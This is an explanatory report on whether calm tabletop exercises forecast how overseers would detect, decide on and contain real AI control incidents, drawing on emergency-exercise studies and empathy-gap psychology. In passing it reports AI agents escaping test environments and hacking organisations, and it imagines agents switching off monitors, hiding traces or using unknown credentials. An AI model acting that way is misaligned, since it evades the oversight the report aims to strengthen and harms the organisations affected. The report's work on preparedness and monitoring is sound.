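# Do calm tabletop exercises predict how people oversee AI in real incidents?

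## What does it mean for a tabletop exercise to predict a real incident?

A tabletop exercise is a session in which people talk through their response to an invented emergency without carrying it out. Governments, hospitals and companies have long used these exercises to prepare for epidemics, attacks and technical failures. AI companies, government institutes and regulators now use them to prepare for emergencies that involve AI. One such emergency is a control incident, in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools, largely on its own) takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. Participants describe what they would do, but they might not do it in a real incident, when harm is under way, time is short and stopping the system is expensive.

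Here, an overseer is anyone whose job includes noticing, judging or stopping what an AI system does. Overseers' powers differ a lot. An on-call engineer at an AI company can often revoke an agent's access within minutes, on their own authority. Withdrawing a model from every customer is usually a decision for executives, who have to weigh lost revenue and broken contracts. A firm that rents the model can switch off only its own agents. Staff at a government institute that tests models can halt their own tests and warn the developer, but they generally can't order a company to do anything. Regulators can use whatever powers the law gives them, such as demanding documents, imposing fines or, in some places, ordering a product off the market, though they may first hear of an incident from the company itself. So "stopping the AI" covers several different acts by different people, and a forecast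 about one of them is little help in predicting the others.

### What happens around the table

The *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a standard routine for preparing an exercise. Planning starts at least three months ahead. A planning team chooses the objectives and writes the scenario, and its members don't play because they know what is coming. Management sends invitations with the date, place and length five to seven weeks before the exercise. The invitations should also say whether food will be provided, which CISA highly recommends because hungry participants engage less.

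Suppose an AI company wants to rehearse an incident in which one of its agents misuses a customer's systems. The players are a security lead, a lawyer, a press officer and an executive. At 8:50 in the morning, the facilitator, who leads the discussion, tells them that an agent that was supposed to tidy a database has begun creating accounts for itself. Each player explains what they would do. The organisers then feed them pieces of news, called injects. The customer calls to warn that its payment system depends on the agent, and an hour later a journalist has the story. After each inject, the facilitator asks who decides, whom they would call and how the plan covers this. The players settle on an answer, such as "we cut off its access at once", and a note-taker writes it down. They describe their actions but don't carry them out. At noon, the players assess their own performance in a twenty-minute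 "hot wash", and they can leave by 12:30. Within three to four weeks, the organisers draft an after-action report on what went well, which gaps came up, who will fix them and by when.

Tabletop exercises are calm by design. CISA wants an "informal, stress-free environment" in which players take their time, and the World Health Organization (WHO, 2017) asks for nearly the same thing in its manual on exercises. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) adds, in its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), that facilitators should remind players that they are deciding in a "no-fault environment". This is sensible, since people who fear blame are unlikely to admit that they have never read the plan. But the format also removes time pressure, blame and cost, which are much of what makes a real incident hard. Anyone who treats the players' statements as forecasts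 must either assume that these pressures would barely change what players do or know how to correct for them.

### Exercises in which people act

In a functional exercise, people carry out their tasks with real tools in response to a simulated event. The security lead from the invented case would sit at a console as alerts arrived in real time, and would have to find the right credentials and revoke them, perhaps on a copy of the system. A full-scale exercise also moves real people and equipment, often across several organisations. *Exercises*, a page on the US government's preparedness site Ready.gov, describes it as "as close to the real thing as possible". For an AI company, that might mean taking a model offline and ringing the regulator's emergency number at night. Both formats measure how long a response takes, while a discussion can only estimate it. A player at a table might say "five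 minutes" for a step that would take much longer at the console because the only person with the right permissions is on a plane.

Participants in tabletop exercises typically know that they are in one, whereas staff in an unannounced drill are not told beforehand. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote and colleagues, 2026) reports on 73 such drills, run between January and June 2026 at 69 emergency departments, outpatient clinics and urgent care centres in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. Professional actors came in complaining of fever, cough and a pink eye, and their symptoms and story fitted avian influenza. The targets were to mask the patient within one minute and move them to a separate room within ten. Staff masked the patient in 60 drills, after a median of 2 minutes, and isolated the patient in 52, after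 a median of 11. They did both in 44 drills (60%).

Those figures describe how staff behaved on an ordinary, or nearly ordinary, shift. The hospitals had agreed to take part, the coordinators at each site received a one-page handout on avian influenza once they had a date, and Kyaw and colleagues concede that some staff may have found out. A receptionist who has to notice one dangerous cough among a day's many is in a fairly similar position to an engineer reading through an agent's alerts. But the engineer's problem may spread in seconds, and an agent, unlike these patients, may hide what it has done.

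### Training, finding gaps and forecasting

Most organisations run exercises for reasons other than forecasting. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, a study of the response to a mass-casualty terrorist attack, gives the usual justification, which is that exercises have a potential "dual value" because staff learn the plans by practising them and organisations discover what is missing. NIST, the US standards institute, lists similar purposes for exercises covering IT emergencies (train personnel, exercise plans, test systems).

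Tabletops can be very good at finding gaps in plans. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, review 31 exercises, each two to eight hours long, that they and their partners ran with US health departments between 2003 and 2006. Nearly all the departments struggled with the same things. Participants were often confused about whose job it was to collect laboratory samples and take them to the lab, and in a few places the police were surprised to learn that they were responsible for the transport. Plans for extra hospital capacity did not hold up under modest questioning. One participant had tents and beds ready to go up, but said "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them". None of these problems depends on how people would behave in a real outbreak, since a ward without nurses fails however calm or terrified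 the people in charge are.

A third use of tabletops, often unstated, is to forecast how people will act. A company that tells its board or a regulator that it has "tested" its response, and can shut an agent down in ten minutes, has made a forecast, whatever the exercise was for. Official wording makes it easy to treat a tabletop this way. In *Exercises*, Ready.gov recommends tabletops as cost-effective tools to validate "plans and capabilities". People can check a plan by discussing it, but they have to carry out a task to check that they can do it. FEMA is more careful. In HSEEP, the goals for a tabletop include validating plans and procedures, while validating capabilities appears under functional exercises.

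This report examines only the third use, forecasting. An exercise can forecast poorly and still be useful. It can even make its own forecast wrong by prompting improvements. For example, a team might discover during an exercise that it has no way to revoke an agent's credentials, build one, and then do far better in the next incident than the exercise suggested. Research on whether exercises improve performance therefore doesn't settle whether they predict it, and even that research is limited. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, call the effect of exercises on performance in real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". In 2007, Dausey and colleagues were already calling for reliable ways to score performance in the exercises themselves.

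### Predictive validity, by level and by rank

Test designers use the term "predictive validity" for how well a result in a test or exercise forecasts later performance in the real situation. Measuring it requires both the forecast and the outcome. Researchers who study how people forecast their own conduct often get the two from different groups. They ask some people what they would do, then put an equivalent set of people into the actual situation, as an article in The Psychologist describes.

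James Madison University's teaching page *Predictive Validity* gives two examples that involve different standards for prediction. Scores on a college admissions test should correlate with first-year grades, so it's enough that students with higher scores tend to get higher grades. A satnav's estimated arrival time should be close to the actual one. If an outdated device estimates three hours for a trip that takes more than four, the estimate is bad, even if the device correctly shows that other trips take longer.

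The satnav makes a level prediction, a forecast of how well someone or something will do in absolute terms, such as how many minutes a team will need to stop a system. The admissions test makes a rank prediction, a forecast of who will do better than whom. An invented example shows how much the two can differ in accuracy. Five teams say in a tabletop how long they would need to stop a misbehaving agent once they knew about it. Each team later faces a real incident.

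| Team | Minutes promised | Minutes taken | Taken ÷ promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 4.0 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 4.0 |
| C | 15 | 55 | 3.7 |
| D | 20 | 90 | 4.5 |
| E | 30 | 120 | 4.0 |
| Average | 16 | 65 | 4.1 |

The teams finished in exactly the order their promised times predicted. The correlation between promised and actual minutes is 0.99, which would be an excellent result for a real test. But every team took about four times as long as it had promised. Suppose the agent needs 45 minutes to copy a customer's database. All five teams promised to stop it in well under 45 minutes, but C, D and E took longer than that and would be too late.

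An exercise can also predict the average correctly but get the ranking wrong. If the same teams had taken 30, 20, 15, 10 and 5 minutes, their average would have matched the predicted 16, but their ranking would have been reversed.

Which kind of prediction matters depends on how it will be used. A regulator with one inspector and five companies to visit can use a ranking to decide where to go first. An engineer deciding how much access an agent may safely have needs the level, because the damage depends on the number of minutes. Multiplying the promised times in the table by four would bring each within ten minutes of the real time. But finding that factor would require promised and real times from enough incidents, and the factor would have to stay the same from one incident to the next. Such records are scarce for AI overseers.

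There is some reason to expect errors of level in particular. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimated how long their own academic and everyday tasks would take. While predicting, they focused on scenarios built from their plans and neglected relevant past experience. A tabletop similarly asks people to reason forward from a plan, but the tasks in the study weren't emergencies, so the size of the error may not carry over.

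### The five moments of an incident

"Minutes to stop the agent" also doesn't specify when timing starts. It helps to distinguish five moments in an incident. Onset is when the harmful activity begins. Detection is when a responsible person first knows of it. Decision is when someone with the authority to act chooses what to do, and containment is when the activity stops. Notification is when the organisation tells outsiders who need to know, such as a regulator or the affected customers; it can come before containment or long after. Detection time runs from onset to detection. Containment time runs from detection to containment and includes the time taken to decide.

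Public health officials already time outbreaks in roughly this way. Under their "7-1-7" target, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day, and complete a set of early response actions within another seven. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 events in five countries. Officials met the detection target in 22 events, the notification target in 29 and the response target in 20, but all three in only 11. According to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, officials in Thailand in 2024 and 2025 did much better on detection (85%) and response (83%) and about the same on notification (73%), but still met all three targets in only half the events. If success at one stage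 had no bearing on success at the next, one would expect about 52% (the product of the three rates), though this is rough because missing dates mean that each rate covers a slightly different set of events. The percentages mean little for AI, because an outbreak unfolds over days and across many agencies, while an AI agent may do its damage in minutes inside one company. But the reason for timing each stage separately, that responders can succeed at one and fail at another, applies just as well.

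This matters for tabletops because they rehearse the moments unevenly. In the invented case, the players knew about the agent at 8:50 because the facilitator told them. An exercise that opens this way doesn't predict how long detection would take, and detection may account for much of the delay. The most common obstacle to detection that Bochner and colleagues recorded was health workers who didn't suspect anything. The exercise also leaves out the practical work between decision and containment, since nobody at the table has to make the shutdown succeed. It mostly covers the decision and whom the players say they would notify.

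### When the people differ and when the event differs

A real response can depart from the rehearsed one because people act differently or because the event itself is different. An executive who said "cut it off at once" in the exercise might hesitate for an hour because the customer's payments are at stake. Or the team might revoke the agent's credentials promptly, as planned, only for the agent to carry on with another set that nobody knew it had. From outside, both look like a plan that failed, but only the executive misjudged their own conduct. The team did what it had rehearsed, in a situation the scenario's writers hadn't thought of.

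The avian influenza drills have instances of both. Clinicians wore all the recommended protective equipment in 17 of 68 encounters, a quarter, which looks like a failure to do what the guidance asks. The screening questions are another matter. On arrival, staff asked about recent travel in 58 of the 73 drills, and about contact with sick birds or other animals in 7. The patient hadn't travelled. The patient had tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park. Kyaw and colleagues suggest that the protocols came from illnesses that spread by travel or between people and had not caught up with this one, so a receptionist could have followed the script to the letter and missed the duck. (Clinicians asked about animals later on in about 61% of the encounters with data.)

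The two causes also overlap. Some of the clinicians without gowns may not have suspected avian influenza, particularly in winter, with ordinary flu going around, and people who don't recognise an event don't use the plan that covers it. A regulator who relied on a promise of ten minutes had a wrong forecast either way, but anyone who wants to know whether calm people misjudge themselves has to separate the two causes, which is hard to do after the fact. A clean comparison would need the same people to face the same event twice, once in discussion and once for real, and real incidents rarely match the last exercise.

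## What have AI companies and governments rehearsed?

None of the main AI exercises on public record quite matches the invented case of the database agent, in which a company's staff have to stop its own system. The closest ones involve runaway agents, but they put players in White House roles, without direct control of the systems. AI companies, which have that control, also hold exercises but say very little about them.

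### Exercises with AI as the target

In 2024, CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They worked through how they would share information and coordinate after a cybersecurity incident involving an AI system. An executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, described simulating "the compromise of a critical AI system". Other participants came from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. CISA's list of participants doesn't name Anthropic or Google, though it ends with "other leading technology firms".

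In the exercise, the AI system was mainly something to protect. Under the definition that SecurityWeek quotes, an incident had to jeopardise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or of the information stored on them. It also had to disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. An agent that broke into someone else's server while working normally would fall outside this definition.

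CISA planned a second exercise for later that year, with companies that build AI into critical infrastructure such as power and water. Its players tested a draft playbook on how companies and government should work together in AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists aims for both exercises that include finding opportunities to share information, examining companies' response procedures and spotting weaknesses in their plans, but not timing a response. Neither of CISA's accounts mentions anyone operating a real stop mechanism. CISA has put the first scenario online without a record of what the players decided, so outsiders can't know what companies such as OpenAI said they would do.

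### Runaway agents, seen from the White House

RAND, a US research organisation, has come closer to rehearsing a control incident, though the incident it imagined was enormous. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour tabletop that required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator acted as National Security Advisor. In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, an expert told them that AI agents outside anyone's control had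 carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun taking over factories. In both turns, the players had to recommend a response to the president.

The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. They predicted that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if that action was itself disruptive, but they made this prediction in an exercise where disruption had no real consequences.

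Nobody operated a stop mechanism, and the players weren't sure that one existed. In all four runs they questioned whether the United States could shut down vulnerable systems on a wide scale. They wanted to know what to unplug first and how emergency measures would affect the economy and society. Their uncertainty is useful information about gaps in the plans.

The exercise is weaker as a forecast of what real officials would do, partly because most of the players were analysts. By RAND's count, 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth run had only officials, but 11 of the 12 players in the third were analysts, nine of them junior. A junior analyst's recommendations while playing the Secretary of State are weak evidence of what any actual Secretary of State would do, and RAND had told players that they needn't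 imitate real office-holders.

Notetakers recorded every discussion, but Smith and colleagues pool the notes into issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought important. They don't report which player recommended a shutdown or how long that player took to decide. The organisers also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, which is fine for drawing out ideas but makes the runs harder to compare.

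*Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a simulation with similar roles, held on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Players represented the CIA, the State Department and China, among others. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference, and had to decide "in real time" what to believe and what to do. The institute doesn't give the number of players or the length of the session, and it mentions no real stop mechanism. It lists questions the teams struggled with, including how to verify the intelligence and contain the threat, but not their answers. One participant, Peter Huang, concluded that "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual".

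(Some exercises are further removed still. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington in a Taiwan crisis, and an AI agent played Beijing.)

### A game in which players could break their word

Intelligence Rising is a game about the race to build advanced AI, in which players act as governments and technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each. Players negotiate as well as choose actions, so what they say can differ from what they do. But they have no single incident to respond to and no real system to stop.

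Players who ran companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority inside the firm. Deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. This could mean that promises fail under competition, even in a calm room with nothing at stake. It could also mean that the players were acting out what they already believed about technology companies, in which case the game shows how they think other people behave but not how they would behave themselves. The evidence can't settle this because it comes from the recollections of three lead facilitators, gathered by an independent interviewer, rather than from a log of each promise and the move that followed.

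### The companies' own exercises

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 9 October 2026, reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. According to the article, the executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company "conducts preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through" various scenarios, and that it doesn't treat these as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

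The OpenAI statement doesn't specify who takes part, for how long, what they decide, whether they practise shutting a model down, or whether they keep a record. The word "discuss" suggests a tabletop exercise, but "work through" could describe almost any kind of exercise.

The planning that Curi describes focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws passed after a disaster. Lawson (2026) objects in *The Day After 2* that cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years, in which people treat catastrophe as inevitable and assume that the public will panic, and then the news media take the scenario as evidence of the threat. Lawson is right that rehearsing a disaster doesn't make it more likely, but the objection doesn't address whether executives would do in a real disaster what they say they would do in a rehearsal. The companies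 may well run more practical exercises too, and they would have good reason to keep the details of their emergency response from attackers.

### Which moments the players faced

In any exercise, the organisers create the onset, so the table shows how four sets of exercises treated the other moments. It leaves out Intelligence Rising, which doesn't follow a single incident.

| Exercise | Detection | Decision | Containment | Notification |
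|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Not a stated aim | Discussed as part of response procedures | Discussed at most | Main subject |
| RAND, 2025 | Organisers announced the attack but at first not its cause | Main subject | Players doubted that a wide shutdown was feasible | Touched on through cooperation with China |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | Players judged ambiguous intelligence | Main subject | Discussed | Discussed as coordination between agencies |
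| Companies, as Curi reports | Taken for granted | Not disclosed | Taken for granted | Main subject, in the form of political outreach |

The RAND and Institute for Security and Technology exercises tested working out what has happened, which the five moments leave out. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists this "verification" as a separate step between detection and response. An engineer who sees strange accounts appearing knows that something is wrong, but the cause could be an agent, a bug or a hacker, and the right response may depend on which it is. Here, the time spent finding out counts towards containment time. RAND's players learned the cause from a briefing, after a simulated week. In a real incident, somebody has to find the cause, possibly while the agent is deleting its traces.

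Companies and governments practice detection least, and overseers may need that practice most. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of AI agents may have escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. In many real incidents, then, a person would first have to decide whether to believe an automated alert.

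### No check against a later incident

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing any of these exercises with what the players or their organisations did in a later incident. Timing explains some of this. CISA held its exercises in 2024, and RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology published their accounts in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others did not say until the summer of 2026 that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

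A rough comparison might now be possible for OpenAI, which took part in CISA's first exercise and had a real incident two years later. If CISA kept notes on what OpenAI's players said they would share and with whom, someone could compare them with what the company did. The comparison would cover only one company, and a mismatch could arise because the incident was a different kind of event from the one rehearsed, or because different staff handled it.

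A better test would need records of forecasts that specify a role, an action, a time and the conditions, for example "the on-call engineer will revoke all of the agent's credentials within ten minutes of the first alert, without asking an executive". The published accounts contain no forecasts like this, only the topics, worries and wish lists that their organisers wanted to collect.

### What official guidance asks for

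In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI. The document's definition of a control incident includes breaches of safeguards meant to ensure human oversight. It excludes cases in which a hacker tricks the agent, because the agent is then following someone's instructions. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. CISA's 2024 exercises mostly rehearsed ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

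The definition covers incidents that never affect an outsider. When NSA (2026) announced the practices, it described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, which sounds narrower. If an agent switched off its own monitor and engineers stopped it before it did anything else, that would be a control incident under the full definition but arguably not under the NSA's summary. An organisation that scores its forecasts would have to choose between the two definitions.

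The agencies ask organisations to run "drills and simulations" that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting, which is a broader range than any of the public exercises covered. But the recommendation is a single sentence and doesn't specify whether staff should use real tools or know about the drill beforehand. The agencies also want clear criteria for recognising incidents and scoring their severity, although they list severity scores as future work. Until there is a common scale, one company may call an event minor when another would treat it as an emergency.

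More important for prediction, the agencies recommend a policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios in advance, along with infrastructure to enforce it automatically. People would make the decision while calm, and software would carry it out. Where that works, nobody has to predict whether an engineer will hesitate. But someone still chooses the trigger, and someone can probably override it or turn it off after a few false alarms. The policy also covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of.

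According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. The two recommendations are compatible if software stops the agent and executives decide what happens next. But executives have the most to lose from a long pause, so an exercise with only engineers would miss the decision that is hardest to predict.

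RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, nobody can judge whether a team escalated too late, which makes it hard to score forecasts of how teams will respond in real incidents. The report recommends that developers set escalation protocols and hold regular training exercises "to ensure their effectiveness", though a tabletop exercise alone may not do that.

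Some preparations don't require predicting how people will behave. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagine that an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. They ask who would detect this, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. In a small pilot, they judged that existing institutions were less able to improvise a response to loss of control than to AI-enabled biological or cyber threats. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a gap in any one of them could make the whole response fail. These results are tentative, as the team acknowledges, because it did the rating itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities.

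Who is in charge during an AI incident is also unsettled outside government. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's summary of the findings, lists clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. People who rehearse a response today may therefore be practicing roles that someone else will hold in a real incident.

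Gruetzemacher deals most directly with the losses that stopping an AI system would cause. For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic "circuit-breakers", like the halts that stop trading when a market crashes. If an AI system actively resisted, people would have to authorise each step, up to shutting down power supplies. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise such a shutdown if they know that the damage will be manageable, and so recommends investing in backup food, medicine and power. This is plausible, and RAND's players did ask for estimates of the damage. But none of these exercises tested the claim, because the players lost nothing by stopping.

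## Why do calm people misjudge how they will act under strong feeling?

The players in these exercises were calm, and they lost nothing by stopping an AI system. George Loewenstein, a professor of economics and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that calm people misjudge what they will do under strong feeling, even when they are sincere and know the facts. If so, an executive who says "cut it off at once" in an exercise may mean it and still hesitate for an hour in a real incident.

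### What strong feeling does to a decision

The theory is about visceral states, which are bodily or emotional states such as fear, pain, craving or embarrassment that push people towards particular actions. *Out of Control* (Loewenstein, 1996) defines them by two features: they feel good or (more often) bad in themselves, and they change how much a person wants other things. Fear, for example, is unpleasant and makes escape more attractive.

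As a visceral state grows stronger, it narrows attention in three ways. People focus on whatever would relieve the state, so a cocaine addict on a binge loses interest in sleep, money and family. They also focus on the present, but only when it comes to what they crave. A hungry person is short-sighted about food but probably no more short-sighted than usual about money. Finally, people focus on themselves. Loewenstein retells a friend's account of a transatlantic flight on which the plane suddenly dived, only about half the oxygen masks dropped, and passengers fought over them.

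Mild visceral states, such as slight sleepiness or fear, do little harm. Someone who is slightly sleepy leaves work early, which is reasonable. A sleepier person switches off the alarm and regrets it later, and a very sleepy one may fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. Similarly, a little fear leads to sensible precautions, but extreme fear can make people panic or freeze. An overseer's fear could therefore speed up their response or paralyse them, and the theory doesn't include a threshold between the two.

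Loewenstein also expresses the theory in the notation of decision theory. In slightly simplified form, the total value of a plan is

U = Σₜ u(xₜ, αₜ, t)

where xₜ is what the person does or consumes at time t, and αₜ is the strength of their hunger, fear and so on at that time. Let v(x, α) be the value that a person's behaviour shows an option x to have in state α, and let v̂(x, α) be the value they predicted beforehand. Loewenstein proposes that when α′ is a stronger state than α,

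if v̂(x′, α′) = v̂(x, α), then v(x′, α′) > v(x, α).

Suppose someone who has just eaten predicts that they would value a biscuit when starving as much as a full dinner when slightly hungry. Once they are starving, they will value the biscuit more than that. The inequality shows the direction of the error but not its size, so it can't be used to calculate a correction like the factor of four in the invented table of five teams. Loewenstein called this proposition and six related ones tentative.

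### Why the force of a feeling is hard to imagine

Memory is part of the explanation. People can recall a face or a tune at will, but Loewenstein argues that they can rarely do the same with a sensation. In a 1993 study that Loewenstein cites, Morley asked people to remember a painful event. 59% could recall at least something of what the pain had been like, 41% couldn't recall the sensation at all, and nobody felt it again. Remembering that an event hurt doesn't help people much in judging what they would give to make the pain stop.

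In *Changing Places*, a review of research on the subject, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) add that emotion changes people in ways they can't easily observe in themselves. It directs their attention, makes events seem closer, affects how they interpret ambiguous information and makes some actions more tempting. A frightened engineer might see an odd log entry as an attack when a calm one would see it as a bug. To predict this, the calm engineer would have to imagine noticing different things, which is harder than imagining being afraid.

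People can therefore misjudge their behaviour without underestimating how bad they will feel. Psychologists have often found that people overestimate how intense their feelings will be. The review reconciles the two findings by distinguishing feelings from actions. Someone facing an embarrassing performance can feel better by deciding that it doesn't matter or by refusing to perform, and people may fail to foresee either response. An overseer could correctly predict that they would be terrified but still be wrong about what they would do.

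In 2005, Loewenstein described the error as a hot-cold empathy gap, which runs in both directions. People in a calm ("cold") state underestimate how an aroused ("hot") state will change their choices, and people in a hot state underestimate how much their choices will change once they cool down. For example, someone who is ill cancels appointments for later in the week, then recovers the next day. A team that has just had a frightening incident might likewise write rules that it finds unbearably strict a month later. Researchers have studied this hot-to-cold error less, and it matters less for tabletop exercises because people hold them when they are calm.

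### Dancing for two dollars

Embarrassment should be easy to predict, because most people know it well and can bring some of it back by remembering a blunder. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2012) reasoned in *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* that if people misjudge even this feeling, the problem must be fairly general.

In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates could sign up to earn $2 by telling their class a funny story five days later. About half of them chose before watching an 82-second clip from the horror film *The Shining*, and the rest chose after it. Five days later, just before the performance, the experimenters asked everyone again.

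The second experiment involved 207 undergraduates, in classes of about 20. Some had to decide whether to accept $2 to dance alone in front of the class for three minutes to James Brown's "Sex Machine". The others only predicted what they would decide, some while calm and the rest just after watching a frightening or angering clip.

| Performance | Calm students who said yes in advance | Frightened or angered students who said yes in advance | Students who agreed when it was real |
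|---|---|---|---|
| Funny story | 10 of 30 (33%) | 2 of 31 (6%) | 4 of the 30 calm students, none of the 31 frightened ones |
| Dance | 17 of 52 (33%) | 11 of 90 (12%) | 2 of 61 (3%), a separate group |

Both times, the calm students overestimated how brave they would be. In the dancing experiment, films that made students afraid or angry closed about 70% of the gap between prediction and reality. The films closed only about a third of the gap when students were asked how much pay they would want for dancing. On average, calm students predicted they would dance for $8.68 and frightened or angry ones predicted $17.01, but students who faced a real dance wanted $33.34.

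In the storytelling experiment, the students' forecasts were far too high on average, but they still separated people who might perform from people who wouldn't. Every calm student who changed their mind decided against performing, so the four who performed must all have been among the ten who signed up. The 20 who had declined in advance declined again. If overseers are similar, a player who admits in an exercise that they would hesitate is more believable than one who says they wouldn't. But this evidence comes from only 30 students, and signing up may itself have made some of them more willing to perform. None of the frightened students, most of whom had declined in advance, performed.

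In a third experiment, Van Boven and colleagues used exercise, which tends to reduce anxiety and raise confidence, to try to make people bolder. They asked 48 people at a university gym, either before or after exercise, whether they would dance in front of an audience for $5. Half of those asked before exercise said yes, compared with 19 of the 24 asked afterward. Nobody in this experiment danced, so the experimenters could only guess that the second group's predictions were less accurate.

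To check whether a scary film simply makes people reluctant to do anything, the team asked another 82 students about dancing and also about transcribing two interviews, which is tedious but not embarrassing. The share willing to dance fell from 28% to 12% with the scary film, a difference that could fairly easily be chance, while the share willing to transcribe barely changed (50% and 45%). Saying yes to a hypothetical request has no consequences, which could explain much of the dancing result. But it doesn't explain why the films mattered, and the storytellers believed that they were really signing up. The experimenters never measured how afraid or embarrassed anyone felt, so the role of emotion remains an inference.

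People don't always overestimate their courage, either. In a 1980 study by Sherman, they underestimated their willingness to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that this is because singing to a stranger on the phone is less embarrassing, and because people find it harder to refuse a favour than a paid offer. Both explanations are reasonable, but they were proposed after the result was known. They also imply that a small change in who asks, and how, might reverse the error.

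### Craving and pain

Smokers have felt cravings thousands of times. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) tested whether 98 of them could predict what a craving would make them do. The University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting* describes the procedure. One group came to a first session after 12 hours without smoking and held a lit cigarette they were not allowed to smoke. A second group smoked right up to the session. Both groups named the smallest payment they would accept to put off smoking for five minutes at a later session, when everyone would be craving. A third group attended only the later session.

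At that session the smokers could change their price. Nearly half of those who had named it while calm asked for more, compared with a quarter of those who had been craving both times. The difference supports the theory, but it isn't enormous, and more than half of the calm smokers didn't raise their price.

Christensen-Szalanski (1984), whose study Loewenstein describes, asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during labour. A majority wanted to avoid it, but most changed their minds. None did so until labour began, which suggests that the pain, and not simply the approach of the birth, changed their minds. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds. These reversals weren't necessarily mistakes, but the women's calm choices poorly predicted their later ones.

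People can also misjudge the effect of pain after it has passed. In a 2006 experiment described in the 2013 review, participants took a memory test while in pain from ice water and later estimated how much the pain had affected their scores. Those who were free of pain by then underestimated its effect, while those back in ice water judged it accurately. After an AI incident, calm reviewers might similarly blame an engineer's character for a delay that fear caused, and the engineer might even agree with them.

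### How well the finding has held up

The experiments are small, and many come from the same few researchers. Loewenstein, for example, worked on the embarrassment experiments, the smoking study and the review. There seems to be no large direct replication of the embarrassment experiments and no meta-analysis of empathy-gap studies.

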